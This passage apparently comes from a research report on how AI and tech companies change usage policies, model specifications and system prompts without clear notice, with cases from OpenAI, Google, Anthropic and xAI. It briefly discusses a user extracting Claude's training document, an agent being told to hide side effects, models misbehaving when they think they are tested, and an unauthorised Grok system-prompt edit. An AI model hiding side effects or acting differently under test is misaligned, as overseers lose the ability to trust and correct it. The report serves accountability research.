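| YouTube: estimates users' ages by machine learning | Jul 29, 2025 | Aug 13, 2025 | 15 | No |
| YouTube: renames a category of content that cannot earn money | Jul 2, 2025 | Jul 15, 2025 | 13 | No |
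| YouTube: removes colloidal silver from its list of harmful substances | – | Oct 9, 2025 | None | No |
| Facebook: adds a content protection feature for creators | – | Nov 18, 2025 | None | No |
| Facebook: removes accounts for interacting with violating content | – | Sep 20, 2025 | None | No |
| LinkedIn: bans political advertisements | – | Oct 2, 2025 | None | No |
| LinkedIn: uses data to train AI | – | Unclear | None | No |
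| TikTok: introduces access to its commercial content library | – | Dec 26, 2025 | None | No |
| TikTok: moves US users to a separate company | – | Jan 23, 2026 | None | No |

Seven of the 14 updates came with no advance notice, three with less than 30 days and four with 30 days or more. The study's summary table lists YouTube's age-estimation update under 30 days or more, but the dates in the annex are 15 days apart. Two of the updates took effect outside the study's intended period of August to December 2025.

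The team was building a classification and chose examples that differed in timing, channel and the choice they gave users, so the proportions don't show that these companies give no notice of half their changes. The "none" entries also depend on what the team could find. The team would have missed an in-app message that no journalist or forum user mentioned, and it suggests that future studies keep test accounts on each platform to catch such messages.

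The examples do show that large companies sometimes change rules without notifying users, even though they have many ways to do so. Six of the 14 updates appeared only in the policy text. Companies emailed users about all four updates that had at least 30 days' notice and about none of the other ten. For TikTok's guidelines, the team inferred the email from a press release.

Community guidelines are the closest equivalent to an AI developer's usage policy, because they set out what users may do. Of the four updates to community guidelines, three came without notice. In one of these, YouTube relaxed a rule by taking colloidal silver off its list of harmful substances. LinkedIn tightened its rules in another by banning political advertisements. Three cases are too few to show whether companies announce relaxations less often than restrictions, but a larger sample built the same way could.

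People can also get less notice than the announcement date suggests. YouTube announced the change to its paid services on August 12 but emailed users on August 22, so someone who relied on the email had 35 days' notice instead of 45. Of the four companies, only LinkedIn offered an opt-out, and it turned on data sharing with Microsoft by default.

### Do people read what they are given?

Even a timely email protects only people who read it. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016) tested how closely people read by inviting 543 participants to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Sign-up offered a "quick join" button that skipped the privacy policy, and 74% of participants used it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a policy that would take about half an hour to read at normal speed.

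Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, enough to read 210 to 240 words at the speed the researchers assumed. The researchers had hidden two alarming clauses in the terms. One allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and the other required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Of the participants, 98% missed these clauses and 93% agreed to the terms.

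The participants risked little by joining an invented network for a study, so they may have been more careless than with a service they planned to use. Their youth does not seem to explain the result, though. The two researchers repeated the experiment with 500 people aged 50 and over, and Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* reports that most of them accepted terms under which they owed the company an organ.

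Evidence from real purchases supports the same conclusion. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used records of every page that 45,091 households visited over a month, and the time spent on each, to study visits to 66 companies that sold software online. Only 0.1% to 0.2% of shoppers opened the licence agreement for at least one second. The version published in 2014, with 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies, again found that one or two shoppers in every thousand opened it, and most of those read only a small part. This is the stronger of the two bodies of evidence because the shoppers did not know that anyone was studying how they read contracts, and they had their own money at stake.

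Making terms easier to find does not seem to help much. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, points out that disclosure works only if it leads more people to read the terms and what they read affects their decisions. In Marotta-Wurgler's research on software shoppers, displaying a licence more prominently barely changed how many people opened it, and those who opened it were as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided as when they were fair. Bakos and colleagues concluded in 2014 that the obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding the licences, since they were usually only a click or two away.

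All of these studies measured reading at the moment of signing up or buying. Change notices could be read more often, because they go to people who already use the product and may be much shorter than a contract. A business that has built a product on Claude also has more reason to open an email about Anthropic's usage policy than a shopper has to open a software licence. But in the nearest evidence, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch found that participants who felt more overloaded with information were less likely to read terms, both at sign-up and when the terms changed. That is a correlation and not a test of different notices, but it suggests that sending more notices could make each one less effective.

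### Can a few expert readers protect the rest?

Economists reply that most buyers don't need to read contracts, so long as enough buyers do. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde set out the argument in 1979. A seller that cannot tell careful buyers from careless ones has to offer everyone the same terms. Bad terms drive careful buyers away. If enough buyers are careful, losing their business costs the seller more than offering good terms, so everyone gets good terms, including the majority who don't read the contract.

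The argument depends on how large the minority is. Let m be the seller's profit on each sale, c the cost per sale of offering a better term, and f the fraction of buyers who would leave without it. Offering the term brings in m − c from every buyer. Refusing it brings in m from the fraction 1 − f who stay. Offering it therefore pays only if

c < f × m.

If a seller makes a hypothetical profit of $50 per copy and a third of buyers are informed, as in one of Schwartz and Wilde's examples, the seller would spend up to about $16.70 per copy on the better term. If only 0.2% of buyers are informed, as Bakos and colleagues found at most, it would spend no more than 10 cents. Bakos and colleagues made a similar comparison using their own estimate of the cost of providing maintenance and support. They found that a software company would do better to lose every informed buyer than to offer maintenance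 and support, and that this would probably remain true if readers were 10 to 100 times as common.

The argument assumes that the seller has to treat all buyers alike, but AI developers make private exceptions for some customers. Some of their customers are large businesses with lawyers, and a few of these could account for a large share of revenue. Such customers might have the influence the argument relies on, but each can negotiate better terms for itself without changing anyone else's.

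Relaxations are a harder case because the people they put at risk are often not customers. Informed buyers can discipline a seller only over terms they care about, and few customers would leave a developer for giving them more freedom.

The case for expert readers is stronger if the experts are outsiders who publish what they find. A company's reputation can then suffer even if none of its customers reads the policy, and Bakos and colleagues explicitly left open that concern for reputation might restrain sellers where informed buyers do not. In a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, Obar (2016) suggested that intermediaries could help people with online terms, just as accountants, software and government services enable millions of people to file their income tax. Open Terms Archive's *Impact model* likewise relies on specialists who use its records, for instance to draft more precise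 laws. One of the archive's collections has helped to detect irregularities in French online marketplaces.

A company will sometimes respond when a single outside reader notices a change. In March 2025 The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted from its website the voluntary safety commitments it had made to the Biden administration in 2023. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said that the company still intended to honour them. Readers could not have learned this from the deletion alone, but a company can abandon a stated intention more easily than a published commitment.

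Publicity does not always lead a company to change course. Facebook's plan to use conversations with AI to personalise advertisements had the longest notice period of the 14 updates. During that period, Naidu reports, 36 civil society organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to suspend the programme. Facebook's parent company, Meta, went ahead in the United States and gave users no way to opt out. It had excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the start, which Naidu attributes to regulation and how strictly authorities enforce it.

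## Documented changes to usage policies

### OpenAI's ban on military uses

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The version published that day barred users from harming themselves or others and kept weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned military use. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the deletion two days later. According to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, few people had noticed it before then.

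OpenAI recorded the rewrite in its changelog. Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* quotes the entry, which gave the purpose as "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". The entry showed when the page changed, but not that a prohibition had been removed. Readers had to compare the two texts to discover that. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* printed screenshots of both.

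Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, but declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Felix later added by email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and that the goal of the update was "to provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions". Felix thereby acknowledged that the rewrite had a commercial or political purpose as well as an editorial one.

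The change loosened the policy, though how much depends on how one reads the old rule, which listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm. The Intercept read this as banning any official use by an army. On a narrower reading, the rule never covered an army's routine paperwork, because that puts nobody at physical risk. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the new wording could let OpenAI support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve developing weapons, narrowly defined. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, saw a shift from safety towards legality and pointed out that much military activity is lawful.

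The effect on actual use is harder to judge. The year before, OpenAI had refused to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the old ban. Custom chatbots on OpenAI's site suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. If so, the company may have stopped applying the rule, or never applied it, before deleting it.

OpenAI later narrowed its prohibition. Its October 2025 policy banned developing, procuring or using weapons, but allowed national security and intelligence uses with the company's approval. Outsiders cannot tell from the policy whom OpenAI has approved.

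### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google published AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list of AI applications it had said it would not pursue. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but does not rule out any application by name. In a blog post that day, Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. Journalists compared the new page with the old one and reported the deletion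 within hours.

The pledge limited what Google itself would build or sell, whereas a usage policy limits what customers may do. Google has a separate policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI, so a tracker that followed only that policy would have missed the change. As with a relaxed usage policy, the people the change put at risk had no contract with the company.

The 2025 principles left Google free to decide on military work case by case. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model on it.

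### Anthropic's 2026 update

Anthropic handled its latest revision much more openly. It announced the new usage policy on October 8, 2026, and put it into effect on November 12, giving customers 35 days' notice, compared with 31 for the 2025 revision. The company published the full text with a summary, and it keeps replaced versions on its website. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts five versions since September 2023. Two of them took effect only 20 days apart, in June 2024, so an archive with monthly snapshots could have missed one that Anthropic's website still has.

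In the overview of its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), Anthropic describes most of the changes as "intended to clarify existing rules". It also mentions new controls for physical actions and a response to abusive behaviour towards models. The table compares some of the old and new rules.

| Subject | September 2025 policy | November 2026 policy | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting voters | Bans personalised targeting based on individual profiles or data | No specific ban | Looser |
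| Soliciting votes | Bans systematic solicitation that could undermine election integrity | No specific ban | Looser |
| Automated publishing | High-risk: requires human review and disclosure of AI | Not on the high-risk list | Looser |
| Fake political movements | Banned in the elections section | Banned in a new section that also covers commercial deception | Moved and widened |
| Equipment that can injure people | No dedicated controls | A qualified person must be able to stop it at any time | Stricter |
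| Enforcement | Anthropic may act if it learns of a violation | Anthropic may act if it suspects one | Stricter |
| Treatment of Claude | No specific rule | Bans sustained and needless abuse | Stricter |

#### Voter targeting

Anthropic relaxed its political rules in two steps. In 2025, it narrowed its ban on campaign content but kept a prohibition on targeting voters, explaining that it wanted to allow legitimate political work while stopping "misleading or invasive" activity. The 2026 policy still bans misleading voters but no longer specifically bans the more invasive practice of targeting them with personal data.

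A campaign may now use Claude to write a different, truthful message for each voter in its database, provided it breaks no other rule. Anthropic forbids sending voters automated messages at scale that conceal their artificial origin, and tracking people's online activities or associations without their consent. It also restricts building profiles of people from several sources without their awareness, but only when the profiles are meant for third parties and are "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". Since truthful targeting is no longer prohibited in itself, this restriction probably does not prevent a campaign from compiling profiles for that purpose.

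The summary gave the political rules their own section, headed "Refocusing our elections section". The heading told customers that these rules were changing, but not whether they were becoming stricter or looser. Press accounts gave opposite impressions. Shanklin's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026), an Engadget article, described the company as "tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms". A day later, Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) listed the end of the blanket ban on personalised voter targeting.

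The change can partly be described as a tightening, because the new text spells out more forms of impersonation, such as content that falsely appears to come from an election authority. But Engadget's timing was misleading. The United States held its midterm elections on November 3, nine days before the new policy took effect. The old ban on personalised targeting, which the new policy loosened, therefore applied throughout the campaign.

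Anthropic moved the ban on fake political movements from the elections section to the new section on deceptive campaigns, where it now covers businesses as well. The ban on voter targeting was also removed from the elections section, but did not reappear anywhere. A diff would mark both as deletions, so a comparison has to cover the whole document to tell them apart.

#### Automated publishing

Under the 2025 policy, a company that used Claude to generate content automatically for outside readers had to disclose the use of AI and have a person review the content. Rijo and Southern (2026, *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*) both report that this category is no longer on the high-risk list. The new list names 11 areas, including law, medicine, credit and employment, and none of them covers news or other media.

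Anthropic's overview described the high-risk changes as clarifying the requirements "in areas like health and finance". That is a fair description for those areas, where the policy now defines which kinds of advice and decisions the requirements cover. But the policy no longer requires a genuine news site to have an editor check an AI-written article or to tell readers how the article was produced. The new rules on deception still prohibit false stories and networks of fake news sites, but editorial review and disclosure now depend on the publisher's own standards or on the law.

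Other parts of the high-risk rules may have become stricter. In 2025 Anthropic announced that the requirements applied only when a model's output was consumer-facing, and called that a clarification too. Under the 2026 text, they depend instead on whether the output gives advice or makes a decision about an individual. The text expressly covers an employer that uses Claude to rank job applicants, even though the applicants may never see the ranking. It also allows some decisions without human review if they are wholly favourable to the person, such as paying an insurance claim in full.

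#### What counts as a clarification

Cornelißen reports that, according to Anthropic, most of the changes reflect how the company already enforced its rules. If so, some of the new wording records earlier changes in practice that customers could not have seen in the policy at the time. A customer who followed the old wording might have obeyed a stricter rule than Anthropic applied, or relied on an exception that its staff did not recognise.

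A clarification can also have practical effects. Cornelißen points out that once a company makes a rule explicit, its clients and lawyers can hold it to the exact words. The new policy, for instance, applies its surveillance ban to "analysis of previously collected data" as well as to live tracking. A firm that sells software for reviewing employees' old messages might have believed the ban did not cover its product. It can no longer reasonably believe that, even if Anthropic had always read the rule as covering such products.

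As worded, the change from "learn" to "suspect" is more than a clarification, because it lets Anthropic suspend a customer on weaker evidence. The same sentence adds two milder responses, a warning and a limit on use, so the company may suspend fewer accounts in practice. Anthropic's overview does not mention the change to "suspect".

Automated monitoring detected the update quickly but was less useful for judging it. ConductAtlas logged the new policy on October 9 and rated the change as being of medium importance. Its model-written summary begins with the claim that the policy "now explicitly divides requirements into three categories", but the version Anthropic put into effect in June 2024 already sorted its rules into categories. A customer in a hurry could have mistaken the update for a reorganisation.

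### Exceptions made by contract

Since June 2024, Anthropic has reserved the right to exempt government customers from parts of its usage policy by contract. Under the current policy, the company judges whether the restrictions and safeguards in such a contract are adequate. In its published explanation of these exceptions, Anthropic gave the example that it might allow selected agencies to analyse foreign intelligence while keeping its bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. This example does not show that every government contract keeps all of those bans.

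The public learned more about the limits in Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon through a dispute in early 2026. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that make final targeting decisions without a human. These two limits are much narrower than Anthropic's public usage policy, which bans designing weapons of any kind and using Claude for battlefield management. The difference suggests that Anthropic was prepared to waive some of its ordinary rules for the Pentagon. It does not show which ones, because the contract may also have included limits that Anthropic was willing to negotiate.

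The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company's products out of defence work. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on September 25, 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

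The government's argument resembles the complaint of an ordinary customer who has built a product on a model, since both depend on a system that its developer can later alter. Most customers can only ask for notice or switch to another supplier, while the Pentagon could demand terms and punish a refusal. It also demanded fewer restrictions. Influential customers may therefore weaken a developer's rules for people outside the contract, even when they make the rules more predictable for themselves.

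OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026 and published parts of it. The agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. Critics argued that the surveillance clause was too weak. Within days, OpenAI announced additional wording against the intentional surveillance of people in the United States. Outsiders could compare the old and new clauses only because OpenAI chose to publish both. Axios reported the same month that xAI had accepted a standard of "all lawful use" for its Grok model on classified systems.

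A clause that permits all lawful uses is also hard to monitor, because the uses it permits can change without an edit to the contract or the usage policy. This happens if Congress changes a surveillance law or government lawyers adopt a new reading of it. An observer would have to follow both the law and the government's interpretation of it, which the government may keep secret.

Developers can make exceptions to their usage policies more openly. In November 2024 Meta announced that it was making its Llama models available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. The models' acceptable-use policy prohibited military uses, so the announcement loosened the rules for these users without changing the published prohibition. The announcement included the date and the kind of customer, but not the terms each customer had agreed to.

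### Changes that nobody reports

Outsiders described the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic changes within two days of the new text going online. These cases may not be typical, because journalists were already interested in these companies and subjects. The Intercept, for example, had questioned OpenAI about its military ban the year before the company deleted it. If a smaller developer had dropped a rule on debt collection, probably nobody would have been watching for the change.

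Published cases also include only changes that somebody found. They show that a changelog entry can leave out an important deletion and that a dispute can expose the terms of a private contract, but they can't be used to estimate the share of changes that go unseen. The recorded delays between a change and its discovery are also biased toward short ones, because a relaxation that someone will discover in 2030 is not yet counted.

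Two independent lists of changes would allow a rough estimate. Suppose journalists report a changes in a year, reviewers who read every diff find b, and m changes appear on both lists. If the two groups work independently and every change is equally easy to find, the total is roughly

N ≈ a × b / m.

In an invented example, journalists find 12 changes and reviewers find 15, with 9 in common, so the estimated total is 12 × 15 / 9 = 20. The two lists contain 18 different changes, so both groups missed about two. The real number would probably be higher, because both groups tend to notice the same conspicuous changes and journalists may get stories from the reviewers. The method also cannot count private exceptions or new interpretations of existing wording.

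## Documented changes to model specifications

OpenAI keeps old versions of its Model Spec public, so readers can compare most of them without a web archive. When it published the first version in May 2024, it promised in *Introducing the Model Spec* to share updates about changes over the following year. It released the second version on February 12, 2025, along with a public repository on GitHub, a site that stores files and records each change to them. According to OpenAI, the repository holds the source text and an archive of every released version except the first. OpenAI also gave up its copyright in the text, so anyone may republish an old version if the company takes it down.

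### From blog posts to release notes

In February 2025, OpenAI also said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would not write a blog post for every update. It has since announced changes to the spec in its *Model Release Notes*, among notices about new and retired models. The table covers the four updates from September 2025 to August 2026.

| Version | Main changes announced | How OpenAI described the rest |
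|---|---|---|
| Sep 12, 2025 | Separates the two highest levels of authority and adds rules for agents | "several other improvements based on public input" |
| Oct 27, 2025 | Extends guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania, and adds a section on users' ties to other people | "minor copy edits and clarifications" |
| Dec 18, 2025 | Adds principles for users under 18 | "minor edits and clarifications" |
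| Aug 18, 2026 | Clarifies how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and adds a section on capabilities and limits | "a few other small changes and copy edits" |

All four notes end by mentioning further changes that OpenAI does not itemise. These may well be trivial, but readers have to take OpenAI's word for it or compare the texts. Changes described as "clarified" may not be small either. In September 2025 OpenAI used the word for new language on the confidentiality of system and developer messages, which affects whether a model will reveal its hidden instructions.

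The September update also changed which instructions take priority. The Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority, and a model should follow the higher level when two instructions conflict. OpenAI's published rules and its system messages had previously shared the top level. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had warned in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that whoever could write rules at that level might direct the model toward any objective. OpenAI renamed the level for its fixed rules "root" and placed it above system messages. On paper, the company can therefore no longer cancel a root rule with a hidden system message and would have to change the rule itself.

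### The rewrite of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. This time it published a blog post, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which argued that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The new text replaced the old one the same day, although OpenAI had given customers 30 days to prepare for its latest usage policy. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the company afterwards asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck.

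Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises OpenAI's account of the changes. OpenAI added a subsection on how a model should use past conversations, memories and other context to understand what someone wants. It also added defaults on supporting human agency and following social norms. It removed most of the detailed style guidance, and models should now adapt their style to what people prefer. Models should still approach questions objectively. Users can ask for a one-sided answer, but models should not assume they want one. OpenAI also changed "the assistant" to "GPT" throughout.

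Five days later, Mowshowitz (2026) published *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, which interprets the changes based on a diff of the old and new texts. The table compares some of the findings with OpenAI's release note, as reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

| Subject | OpenAI's release note | Mowshowitz's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling side effects | "revises guidance" | Moves from root level to user level |
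| Personality | "retires most detailed style guidance" | The sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious" are gone |
| Purpose of root rules | Not mentioned | Less emphasis on physical harm and protecting the chain of command, more on privacy and breaking the law |
| Sources of risk | Not mentioned | A new list of three |
| Delegation | Not mentioned | GPT should not get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly |
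| Simulations | Not mentioned | GPT should treat side effects as real, even in an apparent test, unless explicitly told otherwise |

The last four changes appear in neither the release note nor the two news reports. The rules on delegation and simulations are stricter, so a company trying to hide a relaxation would have had no reason to omit them from the release note. The new account of root rules is harder to classify. Mowshowitz thinks it is a bad change but notes that most of the key elements remain.

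#### Side effects

The move from root to user level is potentially the most important change in the table. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, but a user or developer can explicitly override a user-level one. A side effect is a change an agent makes beyond its task, such as deleting files it did not need to touch. A business could now, for instance, instruct its agent not to report minor side effects, and the person whose files the agent changed might never see that instruction.

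The move may make little difference in practice. Mowshowitz reports an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it had no functional effect because users could already do much the same. A model's assessment is weak evidence, but OpenAI's March 2026 description of the old guidance supports it. OpenAI presented the guidance as a list of considerations to balance against other aims, such as finishing a task quickly, so it was never a flat prohibition.

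OpenAI disclosed the move precisely in a changelog entry that Mowshowitz quotes: "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle." The release note reads only "revises guidance", and Newsroom America, working from the blog post, described the guidance as "expanded". Both descriptions can be true, since OpenAI may have written more about side effects while giving the rule less force. But a business would have needed the changelog entry to learn that it could now override the rule.

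#### Personality or style

Mowshowitz objects to OpenAI's use of "style guidance" for the removed material, which included loving humanity, something he argues is more than a stylistic preference. The phrase may follow the old table of contents, since OpenAI's September 2025 release note placed the model's default personality in the chapter called "Use appropriate style". But readers who didn't know that chapter would more likely have thought OpenAI had removed advice on formatting and length.

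The comparison gives no sign that OpenAI used the reorganisation to hide a radical change. Mowshowitz found that the red-line principles, a short list of OpenAI's firmest commitments, were unchanged and that the chain of command was fundamentally the same. He judged the new Spec "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. However, he describes many passages as moved or reworded piecemeal, and he concentrated on what looked new and important to him, so his comparison could omit smaller substantive changes.

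#### When the notice appeared

OpenAI dated its release note October 29, but Releasebot, which collects such notes automatically, first recorded it on November 6. Releasebot had recorded another OpenAI entry dated October 29 the same day, and one dated October 30 on November 2. OpenAI may therefore have added the Model Spec entry days later with the earlier date, or Releasebot may have missed it at first. The delay did little harm because the blog post had already announced the update.

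The difference in dates could matter more for another entry on the same page, dated November 23, which announces that OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ordinary ChatGPT conversations on December 23. The entry's date implies 30 days' notice, but Releasebot first recorded the entry on December 3, 20 days before the planned retirement. The date a company puts on a notice, like the effective date at the top of a policy, does not prove when the public could first read it.

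### Why a reorganisation is harder to audit than a line edit

In the Model Spec's list of risks, OpenAI (2025) warned in February 2025 that a model might pursue the wrong objective "due to misunderstanding the task" or because a third party had misled it. In April, OpenAI (2025) changed the first cause to "misalignment, misunderstanding the task". With the added word, the list also covers a model that understands its task but has the wrong goals.

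Anyone who compares the two versions will find the edit at once. It adds one word, which lengthens the phrase from 32 characters to 46, and all 32 of the old characters match. The similarity formula that Tao and colleagues used for privacy policies gives 2 × 32 / 78 = 0.82, above their threshold of 0.5. Their rules would pair the two phrases and label the edit a modification, but a reader would still have to consider what the new word changes.

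The same sentence still appeared in OpenAI's October 27, 2025 version, under the heading "Misaligned goals". The list's other two headings were "Execution errors" and "Harmful instructions". Mowshowitz reports that the three sources of risk in the October 2026 version are third-party manipulation, failures originating with GPT, and harmful user or developer instructions. The table shows which new heading seems to cover each risk in the old list.

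| Risk | Heading in October 2025 | Likely heading in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the wrong goals | Misaligned goals | Failures originating with GPT |
| The model misunderstands the task | Misaligned goals | Failures originating with GPT |
| Instructions hidden in a website mislead the model | Misaligned goals | Third-party manipulation |
| The model gives a wrong dosage | Execution errors | Failures originating with GPT |
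| A user asks for help with a violent act | Harmful instructions | Harmful user or developer instructions |

Applying the rules to the headings alone would match only "Harmful instructions" with its successor, at a score of 0.69, and would count the other two old headings as deletions and the other two new ones as additions. Yet every risk on the old list plausibly fits somewhere on the new one. OpenAI instead removed the distinction between a model with the wrong goals and a model that makes mistakes, a distinction Mowshowitz would have kept. A program that lists deletions cannot report this change because no single deleted sentence contains the distinction.

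The old text also tied remedies to each heading. The model was to avoid misaligned goals by following the chain of command and asking clarifying questions, and to avoid execution errors by controlling side effects and expressing uncertainty. An auditor who finds the two headings merged has to check whether both sets of remedies remain and which failures they now apply to. An auditor can check a line edit by comparing a sentence with its replacement, but after a reorganisation must search the entire new document for a rule, which may have been reworded, before concluding that it was removed.

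Each instruction in the Model Spec has the authority level of the section that contains it. A sentence that moves from a root section to a user-level one therefore loses authority even if its wording stays the same. Text-alignment software would miss this change, just as it would miss a prohibition that moves between lists in a usage policy.

Changing the model's name from "the assistant" to "GPT" alters sentences throughout the document, and a diff will mark them all. An auditor can avoid most of these irrelevant marks by using the same name in both versions before comparing them. The auditor can then list every section in each version with its level of authority and match the two lists by subject. It is worth comparing individual sentences only after this matching, starting with old sections that have no match and sections whose level of authority has fallen.

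### Does publishing rules make every change explicit?

The October rewrite largely supports OpenAI's March 2026 argument that publishing rules forces it to make any change explicit. The old and new texts are both public, so an outsider could examine them within a week. OpenAI also recorded the least conspicuous change, the lower level of the rule on side effects, in its changelog. If the rule had existed only in internal documents, the company could have lowered the rule's level unnoticed much more easily.

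But people who read only the announcement can still miss a change that is explicit in the text, as with the four changes that the release note omitted. A published archive lets outsiders find a change but does not notify them of it.

OpenAI also has rules that it does not publish. The October 2025 version of the Spec says that the public text "may not include every detail" and refers to "detailed policies" from which system-level instructions may come. The March 2026 post also says that the Spec omits some internal policy distinctions. OpenAI maintains that the public text is fully consistent with how it intends its models to behave, but it could still replace one unpublished detail with another if both fit the public text.

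The rewrite probably gives OpenAI more room to change its models' behavior without editing the Spec. Under a detailed style rule, OpenAI had to edit the Spec, at least in principle, whenever it wanted a different style. Many styles will comply with a Spec that only tells the model to adapt its style to what people prefer. On the day of the rewrite, OpenAI also made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for free users, which it announced in a separate release note. In future, changes like that will often need no edit to the Spec. General guidance may well suit capable models better, as OpenAI believes, but each specific rule it removes leaves outsiders with one fewer rule to check for changes.

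In its March post, OpenAI itself argued for keeping specific rules. It said that ambiguity does more harm as models grow more capable, and that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate where a model should draw the line. The new Spec is far more detailed than that one rule and keeps its firm limits, so the argument applies most directly to the parts where OpenAI has replaced instructions with values.

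Even if OpenAI announced every edit to its Model Spec, the document would be an imperfect guide to how its models behave. When OpenAI tested its models against the Spec, the later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80 percent range.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 as a list of separate principles, some of which drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 the company replaced it with the long document by Askell and colleagues, which describes the behaviour Anthropic wants and explains why. Anthropic described the new approach in an announcement but did not go through the 2023 principles one by one to show which it had kept. A diff of the two documents would have helped little because it would have marked almost everything as new.

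Well before January, the public 2023 list no longer described how Anthropic was training its newest model. In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce parts of a long document about its character and values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the text was based on a real document that the company had used in training and intended to publish in full. Archives and trackers could not have detected the discrepancy, because the public page had not changed.

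When it published the new constitution, Anthropic promised to keep an up-to-date version on its website. That is a weaker commitment than maintaining a public archive with a changelog, as OpenAI does, because a company can keep a page up to date by overwriting it. Anthropic also put the constitution in the public domain, so outsiders may keep and republish copies. It is safer for anyone citing a passage to save a dated copy of the whole document.

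Changes to the constitution will also be harder to classify than changes to the Model Spec. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October rewrite, if anything, widened the gap. A reader can state exactly what changed if OpenAI moves a rule from root to user level, but two careful readers may disagree about whether Anthropic has changed anything by rewriting a paragraph on how Claude should weigh honesty against kindness.

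Anthropic supplements the constitution with more specific guidelines that it does not include. These may cover, for example, where to draw the line on medical, legal or psychological advice, how to handle ambiguous cybersecurity requests, and how to weigh search results of uneven reliability. A business or a patient might most want to know the exact rule on these subjects. The constitution prevails if a guideline conflicts with it, which limits how far the guidelines can depart from the public text. Within that limit, Anthropic can make Claude more or less cautious about medical questions without changing the constitution.

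Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observed in November, in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, that little independent guidance existed for writing model specifications. The number of specifications to watch is still growing, and Constantin notes that Microsoft published one in September 2026.

### System prompts

On May 14, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's system prompt in the early morning without authorisation, bypassing its review process. The company promised tighter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone can see each recorded edit.

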